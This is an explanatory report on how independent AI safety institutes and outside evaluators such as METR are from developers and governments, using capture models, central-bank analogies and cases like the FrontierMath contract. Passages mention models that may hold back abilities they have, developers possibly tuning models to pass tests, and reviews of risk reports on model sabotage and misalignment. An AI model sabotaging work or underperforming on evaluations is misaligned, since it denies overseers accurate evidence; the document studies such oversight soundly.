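# Independence of AI safety institutes from foreign governments and AI developers, and the credibility of their evaluations

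## What is an AI safety institute, and what would make it operationally independent?

An AI safety institute is a public or publicly backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The first opened in the United Kingdom in November 2023, and a year later there were ten. Most have no power to stop a company from releasing a model. They produce evidence about what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and their readers include ministers, rival governments, customers and the company that built the model. Almost all of the leading models come from developers in the United States and China, which treat AI as a contest. It therefore matters who can pressure an institute, and at which point in its work. An institute is operationally independent when it can decide for itself what to test, how to test it, how to interpret the results and when to publish them, within a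 mandate that somebody else has set.

### What the institutes do

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In a review of its first year, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) described three kinds. Automated benchmarks test a model on hundreds of questions for a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. In uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials, novices or computer science undergraduates attempt potentially harmful tasks using the model, and researchers measure whether it helped them.

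Testers can often avoid dangerous material. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, gave the example of a virus in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). A model that can design advanced experiments on a harmless virus can do the same for a deadly one, so testers ask about the harmless one. Irving also said that evaluations can find dangers, but that the science is too weak to rule them all out. UK AISI accordingly says that its tests are not safety certificates and that it never endorses a model. The value of a clean result therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly and freely the testers looked for dangers.

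The bodies that do this work differ considerably in structure. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and started with £100 million of public money. Its American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in autumn 2026, when the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Singapore's institute works out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and a government agency has overall charge of it, according to the institute's *About Us* page. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which launched publicly in Paris in February 2025, is a coalition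 of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks, and has no single testing laboratory of its own.

Ten institutes belong to an international network that runs joint tests. The Chinese association is not a member. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 it took a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

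The best-known evaluator outside government is METR, a non-profit in California that has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. American states have also begun to recognise private evaluators in law as "independent verification organisations". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reports that California passed a framework for designating them in September 2026, but that it does not require developers to use one.

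### From ordinary queries to model internals

Access means what an evaluator is allowed to use in a test, from ordinary queries to the model's inner workings and the developer's records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model, information about the model, and time.

An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, and sometimes also the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out before answering). Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, which make measurements less noisy. White-box access is full access. The evaluator can inspect the activations (the internal values the model computes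 as it processes a text) and the gradients (how its output would shift if its parameters changed), and can train the model further.

Depth of access matters because a model can fail a test either because it lacks the ability or because it has the ability but does not use it. An evaluator who can only query the public product has trouble telling which, since the product's safeguards hide what the underlying model could do. Access to a version of the model without trained refusals helps, as does access to the chain of thought. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, most of the difficulty of examining the model goes away, but the developer's records remain closed.

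The information covers training data, the developer's own test results and details of its safeguards. The time allowed ranges from none before release to more than twenty business days. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into access levels. AL1 combines black-box queries with minimal information and might be enough for a minor update. AL2, which is grey-box with substantial information, suits a model with a marked increase in ability. AL3, which is white-box with comprehensive information, suits cases in which the decision to release depends on the result.

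### Who sets the goal and who runs the test

Economists have drawn a distinction about central bank independence that is also useful for AI safety institutes. Many countries gave central banks control of interest rates because politicians are tempted to overstimulate the economy before an election. Debelle and Fischer (1994), in *How independent should a central bank be?*, distinguish goal independence from instrument independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own final aims, and could decide for instance that stable output matters more than stable prices, while a bank with instrument independence chooses how to pursue an aim it has been given. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government specified its goals but let the bank choose the method. A bank ordered to hit a given growth rate of the money stock would have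 neither kind.

They recommended granting the second kind of independence but not the first. Fighting inflation can deepen a recession, and they thought a bank insulated from politics should not settle that trade-off alone. The government should state the goal clearly, leave the bank free to pursue it, and hold the bank accountable for the outcome.

For a testing body, operational independence is the counterpart of instrument independence. Whether a government should worry more about bioweapons or biased hiring software, and how much risk the public should bear, are political questions. Whether a given model helps a novice grow a pathogen is a factual question. On this view, a ministry may tell its institute to concentrate on cyber-attacks, but not what to conclude about them. Kalkar and colleagues draw nearly the same line for private verifiers. They argue that lawmakers should set the criteria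 for which systems need checking, and that verifiers should apply those criteria without deciding which risks deserve regulation.

But as in the money-stock case, a government could define the goal so tightly that the institute has no room for judgement, for example by telling it to run two hundred specified questions on a particular model and report the percentage score. The institute would then be only a testing service.

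The analogy with central banks fails in two ways. First, a central bank controls the official interest rate, and no commercial bank can withdraw it over a decision it dislikes. An evaluator usually borrows the model from the company under test, so a government can promise its institute operational independence and still be unable to deliver it, because part of that independence depends on the company. Second, a central bank's results are easier to check. An inflation target is public and the inflation figure is published every month. When British inflation ran above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012, anyone could see it, and Debelle, in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, considers it important that the target was not changed. An evaluator has no comparable measure, and if it overlooks a dangerous capability, the miss may surface years later or never.

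### On paper and in practice

Formal independence is independence written into law, statutes or contracts. Debelle and Fischer cautioned that a central bank with such provisions does not necessarily act independently, and the studies they reviewed support this. Among rich countries, those whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation, but this relationship disappeared once researchers added poorer countries. A cruder measure, how often a country changed its central bank governor, worked better in the wider sample, where countries with higher turnover had higher inflation and slower growth. A statute is some evidence of independence, but the record of who was removed from office is often better evidence.

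UK AISI has some independence in practice but little on paper. In late 2024 the institute welcomed a government plan to put it on a statutory footing, calling this a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) reports that no such law had passed by early 2026, and the institute's website still describes it as a directorate of a government department. No law therefore secures its position when governments change. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) recounts how a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spread responsibility for technology policy across Whitehall in his first week in July 2026.

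Yet the institute has published unwelcome findings. It and its American partner reported that testers could "routinely" get around the safeguards on a version of Claude, at a time when the institute depended entirely on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the company's unreleased models. That one finding does not establish how independent the institute is, because outsiders cannot know how many findings it withheld.

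Rost treats the change of name from "safety" to "security", and the accompanying change of scope, as a sign of weakness, because a political decision removed civil society's concerns from the remit within 15 months of the founding. The change looks less alarming under Debelle and Fischer's distinction, because the government was entitled to set the goal. It would be more alarming if ministers had dropped a topic because they disliked what the testers were about to find, but outsiders would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

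### Qualities that resemble independence

Impartiality means holding every tested system to the same standard, regardless of who built it. An institute can choose its own methods and still not be impartial. CAISI's mandate, on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems but does not mention looking for them in American ones. Even if staff had complete professional freedom in carrying out that instruction, they would still test the two groups of models for different things.

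An evaluator that takes no side between rival states can still depend on the companies that supply the models it tests. Masakhane, an African research community with no stake in the rivalry between the United States and China, built a benchmark called Uhura and used it to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It accessed the models through the companies' commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) rates the project's independence as partial.

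Independence can conflict with competence, because the people best able to examine a model's internals mostly work for the companies that build them. At the start of 2025, UK AISI had neither the staff nor the equipment to study the weights (the trained parameters) of a leading model, and Irving told TIME that some experiments could probably happen only inside the developers. Even a fully independent institute will honestly report finding nothing if it cannot run the experiment that would reveal a problem.

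Accountability also supports independence, though people often take the two for opposites. The Bank of England sets interest rates as it sees fit and then explains its decisions to a parliamentary committee. Debelle calls accountability the bedrock of central bank independence in a democracy. A parliamentary committee also scrutinises UK AISI, but accountability in the British testing regime is incomplete because no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to show the institute a model before release.

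### Where an outsider can gain a hold

Influence over an evaluator needs a point of entry. There are eight obvious ones.

| Point of influence | What an outsider can do there | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | End a grant, or let renewal depend on good relations | Two Singaporean state bodies fund the centre that hosts the Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Appointments | Choose or remove the people who approve results | Until September 2026 UK AISI's chief technology officer also advised the Prime Minister |
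| Seconded staff | Lend specialists who expect to return to the lender | UK AISI hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a looser tie, since they had left |
| Choice of models | Offer one version for testing and release another, or offer none | British access to unreleased models rests on the developers' discretion (Rost) |
| Methods | Write the tasks, the definition of harm or the scoring rules | In a joint test in 2025, Singapore wrote the marking guide that the other institutes used (Adan and colleagues) |
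| Access | Limit how deep the testers look, and for how long | Less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Computing power | Host the test and watch it, or withdraw free credits | Developers agreed to keep no logs of British tests on their servers (TIME) |
| Publication | Ask for cuts, delay or silence | UK AISI often withholds results, citing security and intellectual property (TIME) |

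In 2023 British officials asked AI developers for full model weights, which would have let them run tests on government machines. The developers refused, and the officials decided they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface. Because the interface ran on the developers' computers, some researchers worried that a company could watch the questions and adjust its model to pass. The two sides negotiated a compromise in which the developers would keep no logs and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers would enter nothing classified. This limited the control developers gained from running the tests on their own computers, though the government had already given way on access to the weights.

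Adan and colleagues group most of these points under two headings: design authority (control over what is tested, what counts as harm and how results are scored) and infrastructure authority (control over the computing power, data, money and model access on which a test depends). They also stress continuity. An evaluator may publish freely this year, but that freedom is insecure if it relies on credits that expire next year.

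These holds can affect an evaluation even if no outsider uses them. Staff who know that next year's access depends on staying on good terms this year can soften a sentence without being asked. A hold can also exist for years without changing a result. METR accepts model access and free usage from the companies it assesses, which gives them a hold over it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes only a paragraph and lets readers judge at least the companies' influence over publication.

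### Developers, foreign governments and the government at home

Pressure on an institute can come from three directions. Pressure from developers is strongest over access, the choice of models and publication. Kalkar and colleagues go further, saying the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it.

A foreign government has fewer direct ways to influence an institute, because it neither pays the staff nor appoints the director. It can exert influence indirectly through things the institute's own state wants, such as trade or shared intelligence, or through the developer. Britain has little jurisdiction over the leading AI companies, and the government that does have it could in principle tell them which evaluators may have access to their models.

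An AI safety institute's own government controls its budget, appointments and mandate, and can rename, move or close it if it has no basis in statute. In Britain, Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, a job that included supporting economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. These overlapping roles meant that, for a time, there was little separation between the institute's testers and the people defending the government's growth policy, though they are not evidence that anyone distorted a test.

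These pressures also combine. British ministers have reason not to offend the heads of companies that can expand or shrink a local industry worth £5.8 billion in 2023, so a displeased developer can put pressure on the institute through its minister. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, likewise says that these institutes' influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation.

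A state institute can become independent of AI developers and foreign governments but still depend on its own government, which provides the means of that independence. The government pays salaries that replace company money and supplies computers that replace the developer's servers, if the developer will hand over the model weights. A law compelling access would replace reliance on developers' goodwill, but ministers would draft it. Each step shifts leverage from a company or foreign government to the institute's own ministry. Some of this is proper, since a public body should take its goals from elected politicians. But the ministry can also use its control of the budget to influence the institute in other ways.

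Definitions of independence do not always cover pressure from an institute's own government. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as freedom from undue influence by developers and by whoever supplies the infrastructure, which includes a ministry only when it is the supplier. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that a central body testing AI for British policing would need independence from vendors, from the police, and from the parts of government that have staked political capital on AI making the service more productive. National institutes work for governments with much larger stakes of that kind. Even if an institute refused every company's money and every foreign request, a minister could still delay its report until after a trade visit.

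## Why does an evaluator's independence change what its results tell a reader?

A test result is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts were different. If an institute would have passed a model whether or not it was dangerous, the pass is not evidence of safety, even if it happens to be correct. Most readers of an evaluation see only a verdict and perhaps an outline of the methods. They don't see any bargaining over access or a minister's request to remove a paragraph, so they have to guess how likely it is that someone other than the testers decided the result, and that guess can matter more than the quality of the test.

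### A pass from an evaluator that may be captured

Suppose an official must decide whether hospitals may use a new model, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An honest evaluator passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. The official also thinks there is a probability c that an outsider has captured the evaluator, which would therefore pass every model whatever its testers find.

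If c is zero, a test of 100 safe models and 100 unsafe ones passes 95 of the safe models and 10 of the unsafe ones. About 90% of the models that pass (95 of 105) are therefore safe.

Now let c be 0.5. Half of the safe models meet a captured evaluator and all 50 pass, while the honest test passes 47.5 of the other 50, which makes 97.5. Among the unsafe models, 50 pass through capture and another 5 through honest error, which makes 55. A pass now means safety in 97.5 cases out of 152.5, or 64%. For any value of c, the official's belief after a pass is

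(0.95 + 0.05c) / (1.05 + 0.95c)

If an official starts at even odds that a model is safe, a pass raises that probability to 83% when there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is captured, but only to 52% when the chance is 90%. Even a 10% chance of capture weakens a pass as evidence of safety, because it nearly doubles the share of unsafe models that pass, from 10% to 19%.

A more accurate test does little to fix this. At c = 0.5, a test that never made an honest mistake would raise the official's belief after a pass only from 64% to 67%, while keeping the imperfect test and cutting c to 0.1 would raise it to 83%. Repeating the test with the same evaluator doesn't help much either, because an evaluator captured for the first test is still captured for the second. Two passes from the same evaluator raise the official's belief to 65%, while passes from two evaluators, each with a separate 50%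 chance of capture, raise it to 76%.

Independence does not make up for a lack of competence, though. If a wholly independent evaluator uses a weak test that passes 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, the official can be only 54% confident that a model that passes is safe. That is about as confident as the official would be after a pass on a strong test from an evaluator that is almost certainly captured.

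### Findings against the evaluator's own interest

Unlike a pass, a fail can only come from an honest evaluator, because a captured one in this example never fails a model. Capture removes fails for safe and unsafe models in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays at 5 to 90, and a fail lowers the official's belief in safety to about 5% at every value of c below 1. Capture does make fails rarer. Honest testers would fail almost half of these models, but at c = 0.9 the official would hear of a fail for about one in twenty.

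The same reasoning applies in reverse to an evaluator suspected of hostility towards a rival country's models. If a hostile evaluator would fail every such model, a fail is weaker evidence about the model, but a pass is as strong as it would be from an independent evaluator.

| Probability of capture (c) | Suspected of favouring the developer: belief in safety after a pass | After a fail | Suspected of hostility to the developer: belief in safety after a pass | After a fail |
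|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 5% | 90% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 5% | 90% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 5% | 90% | 48% |

UK AISI criticized Claude's safeguards, a finding against its own interest. Even a reader who suspected the institute of going easy on Anthropic to keep its access had little reason to discount the criticism.

That conclusion needs some care, because a shrewd captured evaluator would occasionally criticise a model on something minor to make the important pass more believable. If a captured evaluator fails one model in twenty at random, then at c = 0.9 the official who sees a fail still puts the probability that the model is safe at 27%, instead of 5%. The more a finding damages the party suspected of influence, the less likely it is to be token criticism.

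It also helps to know which way an evaluator leans, because a reader who doesn't know has to discount both passes and fails. If a reader sees a 25% chance that the evaluator passes everything and a 25% chance that it fails everything, a pass raises their confidence that the system is safe only to 71%, and a fail lowers it only to 28%.

### Evaluators that lean but still look at the evidence

Outright capture is less likely than an institute wanting its readers to be a little calmer, or a little more alarmed, than the evidence warrants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when a listener cannot check what an informed party with such a preference reports, that party can credibly communicate only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in.

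A simple version of Crawford and Sobel's model shows why. Suppose an AI system's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the evaluator wants the minister to act as if it were 0.1 lower than it is. If the evaluator reported exact figures, it would understate each one. The minister would expect this and adjust upward, and the evaluator would understate further, until the figures carried no information. Two broad grades can survive, "low" for anything up to 0.7 and "high" for anything above. An evaluator that finds a danger of 0.8 wants the minister to act on 0.7. The minister would act on the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high", so the evaluator does better by truthfully reporting "high". When the gap in preferences is 0.05, three grades can survive, and at 0.25 or more no informative grades can. More generally, communication can be more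 informative when the two sides want more similar things. An institute with a known slant may therefore publish scores to one decimal place that a sensible reader treats only as "low" or "high".

A biased evaluator can still be useful. Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, found that under reasonable conditions a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advice should seek out advisers who share their leanings. For example, an official might be 90% sure that a model is safe and willing to block it only if that confidence fell below 20%. A fail on the honest test described above lowers the official's confidence to 33%, which is not enough to block the model. An evaluator inclined to approve might fail only 0.5% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. A fail from this evaluator lowers the official's confidence to 13%, so only the lenient evaluator's result could lead the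 official to block the model. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the same idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected warning from an adviser known to favour a plan alerts a leader to dangers that a neutral adviser could not signal as clearly.

Calvert's argument requires that the biased adviser still respond to evidence, only setting a high bar for it, and that the listener know which way the adviser leans. A captured evaluator that ignores the evidence doesn't have the value Calvert describes.

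Newspaper endorsements offer some evidence that ordinary readers reason this way. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, modelled a newspaper as endorsing a Democrat only when its private information about the candidates clears a bar, which is higher for right-leaning papers. By their formula, an endorsement of the Democrat from a paper whose bar is one standard deviation to the right is about five times as informative as one from a paper equally far to the left. They tested the idea with surveys of about 32,000 people before the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, comparing readers of the same papers before and after the endorsement appeared. The *New York Times*'s endorsement of Al Gore persuaded less than 1% of its readers (Brown University, 2011). The most persuasive endorsements, the *Denver Post*'s unexpected backing of Gore and the *Chicago Sun-Times*'s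 unexpected backing of George W. Bush, moved about 3% (Nieman Lab, 2008). These effects are small, and newspaper readers have had years to learn their paper's politics, while AI safety institutes have existed for only about three years.

### Two rival readers of the same report

Readers in rival states will rarely agree on c, the chance of favouritism. Suppose an honest American institute correctly passes an American model, and two officials had each thought the model as likely to be safe as not. An official in Washington who puts c at 0.1 now thinks the model is 83% likely to be safe, while an official in Beijing who puts c at 0.9 thinks it 52% likely. Suppose the institute then correctly fails a Chinese model, and each official thinks hostility towards Chinese models is as likely as favouritism towards American ones. The American official's belief that the Chinese model is safe falls to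 14%, and the Chinese official's falls to 48%. Both officials have reasoned correctly from accurate reports, but they disagree more than they did before reading them.

An American institute could convince both American and Chinese readers by failing an American model or passing a Chinese one. A national institute can therefore inform a rival government, but mainly with findings its own government would least like to publish.

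If both governments would act only at 80% confidence, a pass on this test is enough only if both estimate c to be below about 0.15. Reassuring the less suspicious government further doesn't help if the other remains unconvinced. Calvert's result implies that agreement is even harder, because each government has good reason to consult evaluators that share its leanings, so the two may read different reports.

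A distrusted report can push a reader toward the wrong conclusion, though in the worked example it is at worst useless. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) examines a puzzle from political research, in which voters who hear something bad about a candidate they like come to like the candidate more. The paper shows that this can be rational if the voter suspects the source of trying to mislead. Similarly, if a government thinks a rival's institute criticizes the models it most fears as competitors, the government could take a bad report as a sign that the model is good.

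Independence therefore has to be real, and both readers have to be able to see that it is. If one of them believes an honest institute is captured, its results are of no use to that reader. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a reader who assumes c = 0 when the true figure is 0.5 will be 90% sure that a model is safe when the evidence supports only 64% confidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the public needs to know whether a developer paid an outside evaluator, whether it restricted what the evaluator could disclose, and how much time and access the testers had. They cite the testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch, as a sign that the field needs firmer norms for such disclosure.

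### What doctors do when they learn who paid

It is hard to observe how officials take an evaluator's funding into account, but researchers have run experiments on how doctors do so with drug trials. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, approached 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. Each read summaries of three invented trials, one each for drugs against high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly gave the trials high, medium or low rigour, and either named the funder as a large drug company or the National Institutes of Health (NIH, which funds medical research for the American government), or named no funder, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. Every doctor saw all three levels of rigour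 and all three kinds of disclosure. The company version also mentioned that the lead author had financial ties to the firm, according to NEJM Clinician.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in more rigorous trials. But when trials were equally rigorous, they were only about half as willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial as they were if the NIH had. They also trusted the company-funded results less and rated the methods as less rigorous, although the methods were identical.

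Later experiments have not reproduced this. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues gave 354 French general practitioners one summary each, drawn from 75 real company-funded trials with favourable conclusions. Average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 was 3.6 with no disclosure, 3.8 when the summary named the funder and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' financial ties. Chance could explain these differences, though the trial was large enough to detect only a big effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues had 395 Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictitious antipsychotic. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 with company funding disclosed and 4.76 without, again no real difference. They believed an unfavourable result more than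 a favourable one, by 5.10 to 4.29. The theory predicts a wider gap when a company is paying, but the gap did not widen. Asked afterwards, the same psychiatrists agreed strongly that drug companies can influence results.

The difference may lie in what drew the doctors' attention. Kesselheim's doctors saw three funders side by side and, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), knew that the study was about funding. The French and Dutch doctors read a single summary and did not know what the researchers were looking for. A busy domestic reader may therefore miss a funding disclosure at the end of an evaluation. A rival government's analysts will look for it, and are probably more like Kesselheim's doctors.

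### Should readers judge the methods and ignore the funder?

Jeffrey Drazen, then editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected to the doctors' scepticism in an editorial that accompanied the Kesselheim study. He argued that a trial should be judged by its design, its data and the fairness of its reporting, regardless of who paid for it. Kesselheim's team partly agreed. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), they worried that doctors were discounting even large, well-designed trials, and thought that rigour should be a main factor in a trial's credibility.

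The principle is right, but it assumes that readers can see the merits. Brody (2012), in *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*, replied that a journal's readers cannot check whether the reporting is fair. In one case, finding out what was misleading about a seven-page article might have required reading 8,500 pages of data. A company can leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or replace the outcome it set out to measure with one that looks better, and the trial will still be large, randomised and blinded. AI evaluators have similar choices, such as how many attempts to give a model at each task, how hard to push it and which runs to report.

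The best evidence that such choices matter comes from a 2017 review of 75 papers, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often, although the evidence on conclusions was of low quality. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and they reported adequate blinding more often. Some of the gap could arise because companies pay to test products they expect to succeed, but the reviewers attributed it to biases that the standard checks miss. One reviewer, Lisa Bero, said there was no validated way to detect these biases (University of Sydney, 2017). Outside medicine, pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat reported more truthfully once the factories they inspected no longer chose and paid them.

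None of this shows how much a reader should discount results from an evaluator that is not independent. The Incidental Economist points out that examples of misconduct in company-funded research do not establish how much more common bias is there than elsewhere, and that other sponsors may also have serious conflicts of interest. The second point applies to state-funded AI evaluators, which have an incentive to please ministers.

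Drazen's position holds when readers can check the claims. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes the unverifiable messages that Crawford and Sobel studied from verifiable ones, where an interested party can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that with verifiable information even a single interested party may reveal everything relevant, provided the decision maker is sophisticated and knows what to ask and what the party wants. For example, if a developer could publish a verified score on a bioweapons test but does not, such a reader assumes the score was poor, so every developer with a tolerable score has a reason to publish. This does not work with a less informed reader, who does not know which result is missing.

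A reader can reasonably judge an AI evaluation by its methods alone if the institute fixed its protocol in advance, published every run and left enough material for a competent outsider to repeat the work. An open-weight model makes repetition much easier, since a sceptical government can run the test on its own computers. When the model is closed and the questions are classified, a foreign reader cannot repeat the work and has to rely on an estimate of c.

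## What hold do AI developers have over the bodies that test their models?

Outside evaluators need a developer's permission to examine a closed model, and the developer sets the terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually grant deep access through one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what is published. Kalkar and colleagues write that a developer usually either volunteers for a test or commissions and pays for one, and that it controls the terms in both cases.

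Such terms may change a result, but more often they prevent testers from examining part of the question or give readers a reason to doubt a result that the terms did not affect. The most complete record concerns Anthropic, because METR reviewed the company's risk reports several times in 2026 and published the conditions of those reviews.

### Permission, depth and time

An evaluator can only ask to test models it knows about. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Without that disclosure, no outsider could have asked to test it. Unreleased models matter because developers use them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while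 the public record still covers only earlier generations.

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic showed METR benchmark results for unreleased models, shared measurements from training, and let METR question the staff who understood the figures. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so it checked Anthropic's measurements with help from Anthropic's staff and did not test those models itself. This narrowed the study, though Anthropic had not refused a request to use the models.

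Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor must trust the company. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. A favourable report from even a well-placed evaluator therefore rests partly on the assumption that the developer told the truth.

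Time limits work in a similar way. METR had eleven weeks for the research-speed study, while the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Testers with five days will run the tests they already have and won't have time to build a new one for something odd they notice on the third day. This limits the evidence even if the developer puts no pressure on the testers and is rushing for purely commercial reasons.

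### Free credits and the FrontierMath contract

METR uses the free credits it gets from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew its credits would disrupt METR's other work as well as the assessment of its own models. No public evidence suggests that the credits have altered a METR finding, but they give sceptical readers a reason to doubt its findings.

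The dispute over Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark shows how much more a developer's funding damages a test's credibility when readers learn of it late. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems, and when Epoch released the benchmark in November 2024, no model scored above 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Around the same time Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and could see most of them with their solutions, and Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 as a check. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

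Tamay Besiroglu, a founder of Epoch, acknowledged in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed substantially had not known OpenAI would have privileged access, and that most of them were unsure they would have taken part had they known.

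When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than the score announced in December. Epoch said that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set-up around the model or a different selection of problems. The public o3 was also not the same model as the one announced in December. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The affair clearly damaged trust, and the secrecy seems to have done more damage than the money. Readers could have discounted the December score if they had known who paid for the problems, but the contract kept that from them.

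### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed a pilot version in 2025, and Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the review (METR, 2025). Four more reviews followed in 2026.

| Published | Risk under review | What METR saw | METR's view |
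|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak |
| May | AI automating research and development (February report) | Further non-public material, plus evidence from the March review | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate to show it |
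| October | Misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings (August report) | The internal version of the report only | Tentatively agreed that the risk was low; found the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment |
| November | AI automating research and development (August report) | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Agreed that the risk was low; thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

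Each time, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but criticized the argument for it. A suspicious reader will notice that the conclusion is the part Anthropic most needs. But the criticisms go well beyond the token complaints that a captured evaluator might use as cover. METR (2026) wrote in May that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey that asked its own staff how they used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarsely worded to show much about risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

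METR came to accept the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. In March, it had similarly said that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident (METR (2026)). This matters for judging Anthropic's influence because the company could choose what to put in its report but couldn't arrange weeks of public use without incident. Evaluators will not have that kind of evidence for a model that no one outside the company has used.

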